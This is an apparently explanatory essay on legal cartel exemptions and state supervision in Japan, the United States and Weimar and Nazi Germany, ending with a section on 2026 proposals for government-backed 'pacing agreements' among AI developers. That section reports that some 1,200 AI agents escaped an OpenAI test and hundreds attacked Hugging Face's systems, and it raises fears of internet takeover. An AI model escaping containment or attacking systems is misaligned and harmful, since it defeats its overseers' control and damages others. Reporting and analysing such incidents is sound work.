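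A firm that relies on a temporary law therefore has to stop when the law ends, even if prices are still falling and the same officials still approve. The American court was also stricter than the Japanese one on motive. It held that competitors may not fix prices for any reason, so the companies could not argue that they were only correcting ruinous competition.

### What counts as active supervision

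US states can also authorize restraints of competition. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned California's raisin program, the US Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not forbid a state's own acts. But a state cannot protect private firms simply by declaring their cartel lawful. Under a test developed in later cases, firms are protected only if the state has clearly stated a policy of displacing competition and its officials actively supervise what the firms do.

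California required wine producers to file resale prices and punished wholesalers who charged less. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity because, although the policy was clear enough, the state neither set the prices nor checked whether they were reasonable. The NRA's open-price codes had worked much like California's system.

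*Federal Trade Commission v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992) involved insurers that jointly set fees for searching property records. The insurers filed the fees with state regulators, and the fees took effect unless they objected within a set time. In Wisconsin and Montana, officials checked some filings only for arithmetic and others not at all. One set of fees stayed in force for seven years while Wisconsin waited for information it had requested. The court held that a power to object was not enough to protect the firms. Officials had to exercise enough independent judgment that the details of the fees resulted from the state's own decision.

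The supervisors must also be independent of the industry. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on a state licensing board, which sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession needed supervision like any private group, and this one had none. It said a supervisor need not manage the body's daily work, but must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, be able to veto or change it, and not be active in the same market.

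MITI would have passed part of this test. It examined the oil companies' figures, refused some requests and delayed one increase, which is far more than California did with wine prices. But its approval was informal, and no law stated a policy of letting companies raise prices together. The test applies only to restraints authorized by U.S. states. Private firms that rely on a federal agency's approval generally need an exemption from Congress.

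### Statutes, approvals, advice and silence

| What a firm has | What it can rely on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that exempts the agreement | Protection for the conduct the statute describes | The firm goes beyond the terms, or the statute lapses or a court strikes it down |
| Approval of specific terms under a statute, such as an approved recession cartel or an American exporter's certificate | Protection for the approved terms while the approval lasts | The firm leaves out a term, or continues after the approval ends |
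| Informal advice | In Japan, perhaps a defense for conduct that follows lawful guidance, or a claim of honest belief | A court finds that the firms did more than the officials asked |
| Silence from officials who know | Very little | Prosecutors or private plaintiffs act later |

Japan created a less certain form of approval in 1983, when a new law let MITI draw up joint plans for depressed industries. Yoshikawa reports that the JFTC could still examine the resulting cartels, and that the two agencies consulted each other beforehand to settle problems. This gave companies some reassurance, but not the immunity of a full exemption.

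Legal doubt discourages some firms from joining and gives those that do join a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a company faces a $100 million liability if a court rejects its exemption, and thinks that filing the full terms with an agency would then raise its chance of being caught by 50 percentage points. If it sees a 20 percent risk that a court will reject the exemption, filing adds

0.20 × 0.50 × $100 million = $10 million

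to its expected costs. If the risk is only 2 percent, filing adds $1 million. Clear immunity can therefore improve the information that officials receive, provided that it covers only the terms that a firm has disclosed.

The Japanese oil companies appear to have responded to doubt about their legal protection by keeping no minutes, so MITI approved maximum prices without a formal record of what the companies had promised one another.

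## Legal export cartels in the United States

The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 and the certificates of review that Congress created in 1982 give American exporters a clearer legal position than Japan's oil companies had. Neither allows competitors to restrain trade within the United States. This limit is hard to enforce because members of an export cartel usually also sell the same product to American customers.

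### What an export association may do

In 1916 the FTC told Congress that doubts about antitrust law kept American exporters from organizing as effectively as their foreign rivals. Congress responded with the Webb-Pomerene Act, which lets members of an export association agree on export prices, divide foreign orders among themselves and sell through a single office. The association must engage only in export trade, and the Act covers only "goods, wares, or merchandise."

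An association loses its exemption if it restrains trade within the United States, restrains the exports of an American competitor, or artificially or intentionally raises or lowers American prices for the goods it exports. Fruit growers may therefore agree on what to charge a wholesaler in Brazil, but they may not stop another American grower from selling to that wholesaler for less.

Firms do not need permission to form an export association, but an FTC rule, *Notice to Commission*, requires a new association to file its addresses, the names of its officers and members, and its founding documents within 30 days. It must file an update every January 1. The FTC can also demand details of its business and conduct, and under the U.S. Code an association that does not supply them loses its antitrust exemption. If the FTC finds a violation, it recommends changes. If the association ignores the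 recommendations, the FTC refers the case to the Attorney General.

Officials learn from the routine filings who belongs to an association, but not what it charges or what it has promised foreign producers. The public cartel registers in Europe at least recorded the terms of the agreements.

### How the alkali cartel spread into the home market

In March 1944 the Justice Department sued the United States Alkali Export Association, known as Alkasso, and its members. The members made soda ash, caustic soda and bicarbonate of soda, which were used to make glass, soap and paper. Until 1941, Alkasso controlled well over 90 percent of American alkali exports.

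Alkasso had been dividing foreign markets with its main British rival since 1924. Under a 1936 agreement, the Belgian company Solvay got Europe, Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) got most of the British Empire, and Alkasso got Canada, Mexico and several other markets. Alkasso and ICI shared China, Japan and much of South America by quota. In *United States v. United States Alkali Export Ass'n* (1949), the defendants admitted the agreements and argued that the Webb-Pomerene Act allowed them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that the Act did not exempt an agreement with foreign rivals to divide the world's markets.

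The agreement also gave Alkasso a reason to control its members' American customers. Alkasso had accepted responsibility for all alkali leaving the United States, so if an independent dealer shipped 100 tons into ICI's territory, Alkasso could lose 100 tons of its own quota elsewhere. Members therefore barred buyers in their domestic contracts from exporting what they bought. Alkasso posted inspectors at American docks, circulated blacklists of "bootleggers" and kept standing orders to buy any loose supplies that exporters might obtain.

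Alkasso also helped support the American price of caustic soda. Many producers made caustic soda as a by-product of chlorine, so when demand for chlorine grew, they had more caustic soda to sell regardless of demand for it. Alkasso gave caustic soda priority over other exports, bought surpluses even from non-members and stored what it could not ship. It normally needed a stock of 2,500 to 4,000 tons but at times held more than 10,000. The American price did not react to the 1937 recession, although export prices did.

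The defendants objected that exports took only 7 to 10 percent of American output, too little to control the price at home. But a small surplus can have a large effect on the price if customers have little use for more of the product. Suppose American buyers take 100 tons at $50, and would take 103 tons only if the price fell to $47. Selling the extra three tons at home would cut the producers' revenue from $5,000 to $4,841. They would be $159 better off giving the three tons away abroad.

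### What the FTC knew about the alkali cartel

The firms had told the FTC the broad outlines of their agreements. But a draft of the 1933 agreement also contained a promise by ICI not to increase its shipments to the United States and a matching promise by Alkasso about Europe. Alkasso's president struck out both. The head of ICI's New York subsidiary explained in a letter that this would "avoid embarrassing questions" from the FTC and would not change what they had agreed. Alkasso's president denied that this was the motive and that ICI had made any promise about American imports. The judge gave more weight to the documents written at the time than to his denials.

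The FTC's advice also had little effect in 1940. Alkasso dropped the clause that made it the only export agent for its members after the FTC had suggested in a different case that such clauses were illegal, but the members still refused to supply other exporters. In both episodes, the firms changed what they put in writing because of possible FTC scrutiny but apparently continued to act as before. The evidence came out through a lawsuit that began 25 years after Alkasso first registered.

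Alkasso also could not rely on the FTC's earlier suggestion that agreements with foreign firms might be legal if they affected only foreign markets. The court said the FTC did not enforce the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law. In 1945 the Supreme Court had ruled in the same case that the Justice Department could sue an association without waiting for the FTC to investigate.

In *United States v. Concentrated Phosphate Export Association* (1968), fertilizer producers had jointly set prices for shipments to South Korea that the American government financed as foreign aid. The Supreme Court held that the Webb-Pomerene Act did not protect these sales, because American taxpayers paid any overcharge.

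### Whether fear of prosecution kept firms away

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in its 1973 review *Clarifying Webb-Pomerene Act Needed To Help Increase U.S. Exports* that firms had formed about 260 associations since 1918. At the peak in 1930, 57 associations handled 19.5 percent of American exports. In 1971, 38 associations handled about 3.5 percent.

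GAO examined agency files and interviewed officials, members of associations, interested firms and firms that had never heard of the Act. It concluded that uncertainty about antitrust law was a major obstacle. "We won't mess with it because it's too risky," one chemical industry official said. Some members of the National Constructors Association, whose companies mostly exported designs and technical know-how, spent two years and about $100,000 planning an export association. They gave up after the Justice Department tentatively concluded that know-how was not "goods, wares, or merchandise." The constructors claimed that this cost up to $2 billion a year in exports, which GAO could not verify.

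The Justice Department disagreed, saying that fear of prosecution had not caused associations to dissolve. It cited a 1967 FTC study that had asked associations why they dissolved. The most common reason was that they could not match foreign producers' prices, followed by foreign tariffs and other government restrictions. Only one association blamed a foreign cartel or agency.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different groups of firms. The FTC questioned firms that had already accepted the legal risk of forming an association, while GAO also interviewed firms that had stayed out. Fear of that risk may have kept some associations from forming, and foreign competition may have ended many of those that did. But interviews about this fear are weak evidence that exports would otherwise have grown, especially when the person interviewed wants a broader exemption.

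### Approval in advance

The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 addressed both complaints by covering services as well as goods and by offering firms a certificate of review before they start to cooperate. Congress left the 1918 Act in force, so exporters can choose between the two.

An applicant for a certificate describes the market, the export activities it plans and how it will carry them out. The Commerce Department issues the certificate only if the Attorney General agrees that the plan meets four legal standards, one of which is that it must not substantially lessen competition or restrain trade within the United States. The holder must then file an annual report updating the application, or the Commerce Department can revoke the certificate. *The Changing International Status of Export Cartel Exemptions* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2005) reports that the government had revoked 37 certificates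 by 2003.

| | Export association, 1918 Act | Certificate of review, 1982 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Associations that only export goods | Any person or group exporting goods or services |
| First step | Start, then notify the FTC within 30 days | Apply and wait for approval |
| Routine yearly report | Offices, officers, members and changes to founding documents | Updates to the application |
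| Government lawsuits | Possible without warning if the association breaks the limits | Largely ruled out for the conduct in the certificate |
| Private lawsuits | Triple damages possible | Actual damages only; the court presumes that certified conduct is lawful |

Like other approvals, a certificate protects only the conduct it specifies. If ICI and Alkasso had needed one, they would still have left the promise about American imports out of their application, because no official could have approved it.

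Officials also have to judge a plan before they can see its effects. Some told GAO in 1973 that it was extremely difficult to predict how an association would affect domestic trade. Officials could use the annual reports to correct a bad prediction, but the reports are brief and come from the certificate holders. In 2024 the International Trade Administration's *Application for an Export Trade Certificate of Review* estimated that an application takes 32 hours to prepare and an annual report takes two. It also estimated that the program costs the Commerce Department about $100,000 a year, mostly in salaries.

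Fewer firms used the 1982 Act than Congress had hoped. Levenstein and Suslow cite the legal scholar Spencer Weber Waller, who listed possible reasons, including the strong dollar of the 1980s, the lack of court decisions on how far the Act's protection went, and firms' fear of giving the government confidential information. The law restricts what officials may disclose, but that does not help a firm that wants to keep its plans from those officials.

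### Why few associations could raise prices

Most Webb-Pomerene associations tried to act as cartels. Andrew Dick (1996), cited by Evenett and colleagues, found that about 80 percent of those he examined fixed prices, divided markets, or did both. The rest only promoted and marketed their members' goods. But members who keep to an agreed price may still gain nothing if their customers can buy from someone else.

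Suppose foreign customers buy 100 tons a month at $100 a ton. If the price rises to $101, they buy 1 percent less in total, and producers outside the association sell 2 percent more. The association's sales then fall by

(1 + 2 × (1 − s)) / s percent

where s is its share of the market before the increase.

| Association's share | Its sales before | Its sales after | Fall in sales | The increase pays only if profit per ton was below |
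|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 90 tons | 88.8 tons | 1.3 percent | $74 |
| 50 percent | 50 tons | 48 tons | 4 percent | $24 |
| 10 percent | 10 tons | 7.2 tons | 28 percent | $2.57 |

With a tenth of the market, the association earns an extra dollar per ton on 7.2 tons but loses all its profit on the 2.8 tons it no longer sells. Unless its members were selling at almost no profit, the price increase lowers their total profit even though none of them cheated.

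Alkasso dealt with foreign rivals by bringing them into the agreement, which the 1949 ruling prohibited. An American association could still exploit any market power its members already had abroad, but it could not lawfully create more by dividing markets with foreign producers. Waller made a similar point about the 1982 Act and expected few associations to have enough market power to exploit.

The FTC's 1967 study also found that associations rarely included enough of a product's producers to have an advantage over non-members, and that many American exports were too varied for joint selling. A maker of machine tools wins orders because its tools differ from a rival's, so it has little to gain from a common price list or sales office. Associations exported no industrial machinery, electrical equipment, motor vehicles or aerospace products, although these dominated American exports. About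 80 percent of the associations' sales were consumer goods and industrial raw materials. The study concluded that an association offered real advantages mainly when a few firms made a standardized product from natural resources that foreign producers could not match.

### Cheaper exporting or higher prices

The official case for the exemption is that exporters can sell abroad more cheaply by sharing an office, a warehouse or a ship. If associations do this, their exports should rise and their prices should fall, whereas the opposite should happen if they mainly exploit market power.

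According to Levenstein and Suslow, Dick studied 16 Webb-Pomerene associations in 1992 and found that export volumes rose by an average of 15.0 percent while the associations operated, and that prices fell by 7.6 percent. Only two of the industries showed evidence of harm to competition. These results favor the view that the associations made exporting more efficient, though the sample is a small part of the roughly 260 associations that firms had formed.

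The alkali case suggests another explanation for the same pattern. Producers who ship a surplus abroad to keep up the price at home will also export more and accept lower export prices. Foreign customers then benefit at the expense of American customers, who pay more. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether prices rose in the United States, because sharing costs should not raise them.

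The efficiency account also fits poorly with who belonged to the associations. Congress had wanted to help small exporters. In a 1970 study that Levenstein and Suslow describe, David Larson examined 47 associations from 1958 to 1962 and classified only 75 of their 455 member firms as small. All 75 were in just 15 of the associations, none of which acted as a single sales agency, so the firms that most needed a shared sales office were not getting one through the Act. Larger firms may still have saved money, but they could more easily have paid to export on their own.

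Waller found that most holders of certificates under the 1982 Act acted as export agents and service providers rather than making agreements with competitors. A 1993 study by William Nye found that more than 40 percent of holders had total exports of less than $50,000. Firms that small are unlikely to influence world prices and cannot add much to American exports. Neither study measured the certificates' effect on prices.

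The evidence makes it unlikely that most associations overcharged foreign buyers for long. It is much weaker on whether they raised prices in the United States, the market that the alkali producers harmed.

### Fewer exemptions abroad, and less information

Both American programs have shrunk. Levenstein and Suslow list 12 Webb-Pomerene associations for 2003. The FTC's *Webb-Pomerene Act Filings* shows five leaving in October and November 2004, three of them from the film industry, and Levenstein and Suslow counted only six by the time their article appeared in 2005. A few firms still use the Act, including the American Date Industry Export Trade Association, which the FTC lists under 2025. Valid certificates of review rose from 11 in 1983 to 153 in 2003, but by 2024 the International Trade Administration counted 69 holders and expected about nine applications a year. Almond exporters received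 an amended certificate in July 2025.

An American exemption does not protect exporters from foreign law. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American companies told the European Court of Justice that their Webb-Pomerene association gave them immunity. The court rejected this argument because American law allowed but did not require them to form an association. The American Natural Soda Ash Corporation, an association formed in 1983, fought competition authorities in the European Union, India, South Africa and Venezuela. It persuaded none of them that its savings outweighed the danger of market power, though the European Commission later accepted a redesigned association for shipping.

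Levenstein and Suslow surveyed antitrust law in 55 countries. Seventeen, including the United States, had an explicit exemption for export cartels, and only six of those required firms to notify the government. Another 34 had an implicit exemption because their laws covered only harm to the home market. The remaining four had no exemption in their statutes.

Nine countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, replaced explicit exemptions for export cartels with implicit ones between 1994 and 2004. Their governments presented this as part of a tougher policy on cartels, or as a way to align their law with the European Union's. But joining an export cartel is still legal in these countries, and firms that do so no longer have to disclose it. Officials in the importing country may have the power to prosecute, but the documents and witnesses they would need are abroad.

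Levenstein and Suslow consider implicit exemptions potentially worse than explicit ones. They would prefer that governments act together to either abolish the exemptions or monitor them. Waller objected to international registration because it could make export cartels look acceptable. He thought governments should use disclosure to find and end such agreements, not to justify keeping them.

The number of export cartels exempt under Japanese law fell from 180 in 1973 to two in 1998 and none in 1999. Exporters still had to notify MITI during the earlier decline, so it probably reflects a real fall in authorized cartels. The count is zero after the repeal because the government no longer grants exemptions, but exporters may still be agreeing on foreign prices.

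## How Germany moved from supervising cartels to compelling them

German firms could form a cartel in their home market without an exemption, and the cartel could sue a member that broke its contract. The government began to supervise these contracts in 1923. In 1933 the economics minister gained the power to order firms to join a cartel. Kronstein and Leighton argued in 1946 that supervision had led to compulsion, although coal and potash already had compulsory cartels before 1923.

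### Cartel contracts before 1923

On February 4, 1897, the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, upheld a price agreement among wood pulp makers in Saxony, whose association had sued to hold a member to it. A court could have read Germany's trade law of 1869, which opened every trade to everyone, as a ban on agreements that restrict competition. The Reichsgericht reasoned that producers could combine to prevent underselling because prices low enough to endanger an industry also harm the public, and because parliament itself raised some prices through tariffs.

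A German cartel still had to find out which members were cheating, but it could then sue them instead of starting a price war. It could also lawfully organize a boycott. Austrian courts refused to enforce cartel contracts, so cartels there relied on boycotts alone. Members feared boycotts so much that only eight cartel cases reached Austria's highest court between 1878 and 1938.

The number of German cartels grew quickly, though the exact rate is unknown. Marburg (1964), in *Government and Business in Germany*, cites an official count of 385 early in the century, an industry federation's count of 1,500 in 1923 and another official count of 3,000 in 1925. He also repeats the economist Hermann Levy's warning that such totals could include a few Black Forest hotels that had agreed on room prices.

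### The ordinance of November 2, 1923

The government issued the ordinance under an enabling act at the height of the hyperinflation, when many Germans blamed cartels for soaring prices. An official statement promised to restore "freedom of the market." Reichenthaler (2023), in *Das Kartellgericht der Weimarer Republik*, quotes Georg Lucas, a later president of the Cartel Court, who thought the idea had come from general politics rather than cartel policy. Cartels stayed legal but had to follow the ordinance's rules.

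| Section | Rule | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreements on production, sales, delivery terms or prices were void unless they were in writing | Ordinary courts |
| 4 and 7 | The state could cancel all or part of an agreement that endangered the economy or public welfare, or forbid a way of carrying it out | Cartel Court, if the economics minister applied |
| 4 | The state could let members leave such an agreement at any time | The minister alone |
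| 8 | A member could leave at once for an important reason | Cartel Court, if the cartel objected |
| 9 | A cartel needed consent to seize a member's deposit or to boycott anyone | The court's chairman, then the full court |
| 10 | Customers could withdraw from contracts if a dominant firm or cartel had imposed harmful terms | Cartel Court, if the minister applied |
| 17 | Firms that broke the rules faced fines with no upper limit | Cartel Court |

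The rule requiring written agreements let officials read a cartel's terms, and a cartel that kept its terms secret could no longer enforce them in court. But the rule did nothing about unwritten threats. Tschierschky (1932), in *Review of the New Legislation Concerning Economic Agreements*, a report for the League of Nations, notes that the ordinance was powerless against an informal boycott.

Under Section 9 of the ordinance, a cartel needed consent from the chairman of the Cartel Court to use two of its main weapons, seizing members' deposits and boycotting firms. Members often left deposits with their cartel, which it could keep as a fine if they broke the rules. The chairman had to refuse consent if a seizure or boycott would endanger the economy or unfairly restrict the target's freedom to do business. In February 1927 the court stopped the steel cartel, the Stahlwerksverband, from boycotting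 a firm that had refused to join. The cartel argued that nearly all iron merchants had accepted its rules, but the court replied that many had done so only because they feared retaliation.

The Cartel Court shared an office and, in practice, a chairman with the Reich Economic Court. Reichenthaler argues that the Cartel Court acted as a true court only in disputes under section 8, where it decided between two parties. When it cancelled an agreement at the minister's request, it was making policy, and it could later lift its own order. Nobody could appeal to a higher court in either kind of case.

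### A member that thought the price too high

Section 8 was the part of the ordinance that an individual firm could use without the minister. It let a member leave a cartel for an important reason, and a reason counted as important if the cartel unreasonably restricted the member's economic freedom, "especially as far as production, marketing or prices are concerned." The firm sent the cartel a notice, and if the cartel did nothing for two weeks, the firm could leave.

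To contest the notice, the cartel had to apply to the Cartel Court by letter, telegram or in a statement that the court recorded. The court then asked the firm for its reasons and sent them to the cartel for a reply. It could also issue interim orders. Its final ruling either rejected the notice or confirmed that the firm had left. The ordinary courts dealt with any further consequences, such as claims for damages.

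One firm that went through this procedure claimed that its cartel's price was too high. A seller with low costs and idle machines may object to a high price because it could earn more by charging less and selling more. On May 17, 1924, the Cartel Court ruled that the firm had to stay in the cartel. The firm had not alleged that the price was "unethically high," and the court had found no breach of good morals.

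This test was much harder to meet than the one in the ordinance, which required only that the restriction be unreasonable. It also made section 8 of little use in price disputes, because German civil law already voided contracts that violated good morals. The jurist A. Blum made the same objection to reading a morals test into section 4, since a member did not need a special right to leave an immoral contract.

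Three months earlier, on February 25, the court had also ruled that a firm could not leave a cartel because of a general decline in business, unless the cartel had caused the decline or the crisis affected members unequally. Firms that had profited from membership in good years could not use a bad year as an excuse to leave. This was fair to the other members, who had also given up sales to keep the price up. But members with unsold goods most want to cut their prices during a slump, which is also when customers would gain most from the cuts.

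The Cartel Court was more sympathetic to complaints about how a cartel treated its members. It let firms leave when the cartel had disciplined some members and not others, punished a member too harshly, charged unreasonable dues or broken its own rule of equal treatment. None of these grounds depended on whether the cartel harmed its customers.

In many cases, the cartel paid the unhappy member to stay. In the example of ten cement makers, if one leaves and charges $11 while the others keep to $12, its profit rises from $400 to $600, and the other nine together lose $400. Any payment between $200 and $400 therefore leaves all ten better off than if it had left, and customers still pay $12. Kronstein and Leighton call this blackmail. The right to leave protected customers only if the member refused the money.

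Section 9 could be used in the same way. In 1931 an arbitration panel told the Dutch electrical company Philips that its cartel agreement barred it from supplying radio equipment to its own German subsidiary. The Cartel Court held that this amounted to a boycott, which Philips's German partners needed consent to impose. Within days the companies apparently signed a new cartel agreement.

### How often officials and firms used their powers

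The minister hardly ever took a cartel to court. Only eight cases to dissolve a cartel or cancel its terms began between November 1923 and October 1926, and all eight ended in compromise. One concerned sales terms that freed sellers from liability for late delivery. In the Depression years, German reports recorded no case of officials using the ordinance to dissolve a cartel or cancel any part of an agreement.

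The economics minister gave a very different figure in 1928, when he claimed to have handled 4,000 cases since 1923. That would be about 800 a year, in a country with perhaps 3,000 cartels. Both figures could be right if most of the minister's cases were complaints that he settled by talking to the cartel. But his total, like the NRA's compliance figures, doesn't show how many settlements meant that the cartel gave way, that the official did, or that the customer gave up.

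Reichenthaler describes section 8 as highly important in practice, but neither he nor Kronstein and Leighton count the notices. As a rough guide to scale, the Cartel Court's numbering of its published decisions and opinions had reached 394 by July 1936. That is about 30 a year for all kinds of case, so the court can have published only a modest number of section 8 rulings each year. The series omits firms that left their cartels without a dispute and firms that took a payment before the court ruled.

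### Critics and defenders

Kronstein, who worked on antitrust for the US Justice Department when he and Leighton wrote, wanted America to keep its ban on cartels. They objected mainly that the ordinance relied on private firms to protect the public. A member that wanted to leave had to challenge its own cartel, often risking a boycott, for a benefit that went largely to other people. They also faulted the law for not defining public welfare. The jurist Franz Böhm added that the government could act only after the damage was done.

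German lawyers objected that the Cartel Court combined the work of a court and a ministry and allowed no appeal. One critic accused it of dispensing "justice with a tendency." In 1928 the national congress of jurists passed a resolution at Salzburg that would have abolished the court if carried out in full.

Defenders of supervision argued that most of its effect did not appear in the formal record, because officials influenced cartels privately through regular contact with the people who ran them. Tschierschky, a German specialist in cartel law, reported that such contacts had produced "good practical results," partly through conciliation offices set up by industry and trade associations. He also noted that Hungary had based much of its 1931 cartel law on the German ordinance.

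Private influence is hard to prove or disprove, but prices offer a partial check. According to *Frankfurter Zeitung* figures cited by Kronstein and Leighton, cartel prices fell by about 10 percent from April 1930 to July 1931, while prices in competitive industries fell by as much as 46 percent. The two groups sold different products, so cartels may not explain the whole gap. But if officials had been privately persuading cartels to lower their prices, they had achieved little by the summer of 1931. The government evidently agreed, because it had already begun to give itself stronger powers.

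### Coal, potash and the emergency decrees

In March and April 1919, more than four years before the ordinance, parliament had put the coal and potash industries into compulsory cartels. Coal producers had to sell through district syndicates, and potash producers through a single national one. The syndicates were organized as private companies, but the economics minister could force a firm to join. Tschierschky reports that coal firms in the minority were regularly forced to do so.

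Compulsion did not always put the state in the stronger position. In 1931 the government wanted to extend the Ruhr coal syndicate because the syndicate protected small mining companies from a sudden fall in prices. According to the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, the syndicate threatened to block the extension unless it got a cut in miners' wages. The small companies then urged the government to agree, since they needed the cartel to survive.

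The emergency decrees of 1930 and 1931 mostly used state power to push cartel prices down. President Hindenburg issued them under Article 48 of the constitution, which allowed special measures in a crisis. Under the decree of July 26, 1930, the government could cancel a price agreement without going to the Cartel Court if the agreement made production or trade uneconomic. It could also lower tariffs to let in foreign competitors. The decree also covered informal price recommendations, which the 1923 ordinance had not.

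Officials used it first against cartels that controlled prices outside their own trade, such as the linoleum makers, who had told dealers what to charge for other suppliers' brass rods. In January 1931 the government ordered producers of packaged food and many other branded goods to cut their fixed retail prices by 10 percent or lose the right to enforce them.

A decree of December 8, 1931, extended this to cartels in general. By January 1, 1932, their prices had to be at least 10 percent lower than on June 30, 1931. A cartel that had charged 100 marks in June and 94 in December, for example, had to take off another 4 marks. If it did not, its price agreement automatically became void, and members that had promised to sell through a joint office could sell on their own again. The government was using members' right to leave as a penalty for cartels that kept their prices too high. Kronstein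 and Leighton concede that cartels made the cuts, but argue that the wage cuts in the same program left customers with too little to spend.

During the same months the government also created compulsory cartels in farming. A decree of December 1, 1930, let it organize sugar factories and potato processors into cartels. It formed the sugar cartel in March 1931, partly to help Germany make agreements with other sugar-producing countries. The 1923 ordinance applied to these cartels, except that members could not use section 8 to leave.

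In July 1933, less than six months after Hitler became chancellor, new legislation allowed the economics minister to create cartels and order firms to join them without a separate law for each industry.

### Whether supervision led to compulsion

Kronstein and Leighton argue, roughly, that once courts and officials accepted that some cartels were good, they came to identify the public interest with the interests of those cartels. Officials then allowed cartels to put pressure on outsiders, the economy became too rigid to adjust in the Depression, and governments had to take over. In their account, the Nazis gave a purpose to an existing system.

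The order of events counts against the strongest version of this claim. Germany already had compulsory cartels in 1919, before the ordinance, so officials did not need the experience of supervision to think of them. The ordinance gave nobody the power to make a firm join a cartel. Sections 8 and 9 protected firms that wanted to leave or stay out, and the December 1930 decree that authorized compulsory sugar and potato cartels had to suspend section 8 for their members. The ordinance therefore cannot have been the main source of compulsion.

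The United States also doesn't fit the argument well. American law had prohibited cartels for decades, yet the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 made industry codes binding even on firms that had refused to sign them. A severe depression could evidently lead a government to compel firms without having supervised cartels first.

Kronstein and Leighton reply that the Cartel Court had begun to give in to cartels before the Nazis took power. The 1924 rulings on section 8 support them, as do rulings from 1924 and 1925 that let cartels decide which firms counted as proper wholesalers. But the court was still protecting outsiders from boycotts in 1927. To show that it changed its mind about forcing outsiders to join, they cite decisions from 1935 and later, when a judge had other reasons to favor the government's policy. Even in October 1938, the court refused to let a cartel boycott a craftsmen's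 cooperative.

Their better evidence comes from countries that the Nazis did not rule. In February 1936 Switzerland's highest court approved a boycott by tobacco merchants against a trader who would not join their association. In Norway, which had supervised cartels since 1926, the control office made some cartel prices binding on firms outside the cartel. So democracies that tolerated cartels could also come to see outsiders as the problem. But neither country gave a minister a general power of compulsion like Germany's, and both had also been through the Depression.

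The 1923 ordinance deserves less blame than Kronstein and Leighton claim. It left thousands of cartels in place, required them to put their agreements in writing, and gave members a way to leave that the court narrowed almost immediately. A government that later wanted to direct industry therefore found organizations ready to use. But cartels had been lawful since at least 1897, so the government would probably have found most of them in 1933 even without the ordinance.

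Ministers began to act without the Cartel Court because of the Depression. The decrees of 1930 and 1931 were responses to that crisis, and Tschierschky regarded the first as a temporary measure that left the 1923 ordinance in force. In 1932 another decree amended the ordinance itself to let the minister use its controls without going to the court. This made it easier to move to compulsory cartels, although the powers were used mainly to lower prices until 1933. The general power to force firms into cartels came only with the Nazi government, which had no interest in restoring free competition.

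### What became of the right to leave

Section 8, which let a firm end its cartel membership for good reason, formally remained in force after the change of government. In July 1936 the Cartel Court still accepted a breach of special privileges in the original contract as a good reason. But by then other rulings had made the right nearly useless to a firm that wanted to compete.

In March 1935 a member tried to leave its cartel because the cartel had given quotas to non-members. The court refused, partly because the member had not tried every remedy in the cartel's own rules. The court also held that once the state had ordered some firms into a cartel, its voluntary members could not leave either, because a cartel had to treat its members equally.

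A firm that did leave its cartel could be left with nobody to trade with. In November 1936 a cartel received permission to boycott a former member, on the grounds that the cartel had asked nothing unreasonable and could expect the firm to return. Under the court's 1927 approach, that permission would have been much harder to get.

Members that stayed also had less chance of a hearing outside the cartel. In November 1937 the Reichsgericht ruled that a firm that had joined under government orders also had to accept the cartel's private arbitration. Three months later a Berlin appeal court upheld an arbitration panel's authority to judge a member accused of underselling, although one of the arbitrators sat on the board of the company that had brought the charge and managed the cartel.

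## The government-backed agreements that AI developers proposed in 2026

The Sherman Act forbids competing American companies, including developers of artificial intelligence (AI), from restricting output together, whereas German firms in the 1920s could agree to limit competition and sue a member that broke the contract. So when Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed on September 12, 2026, that competing developers slow down together, he also asked the government for help with antitrust law. Other company heads supported him within hours, and six days later subscribers sued. By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress to impose limits.

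### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems had begun to do much more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about that summer. The second is an incident in July. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test that OpenAI was running, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet.

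He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that an extra year or two now would let researchers learn from models that do misbehave. That benefit depends on developers spending the time on safety, which a limit on speed does not ensure by itself.

| Step | What would happen | What it needs from governments |
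|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get ongoing access like an employee's, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents | Nothing for Anthropic, which committed to it at once; a legal requirement for its rivals |
| Coordination in democratic countries | Leading developers set common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress" | Support for forms of coordination that are "legally challenging" |
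| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Negotiation, and a way to verify compliance |

The second step includes what lawyers and journalists now call a pacing agreement, a joint commitment by leading AI developers to limit how fast they advance AI capabilities. The first step would provide the monitoring. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work among the staff at some banks.

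It is less clear how much legal protection he wanted. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. It would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Such a waiver could cover only an exchange of test results. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the same request as a waiver to discuss joint limits on pace. By October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

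### What the other companies agreed to

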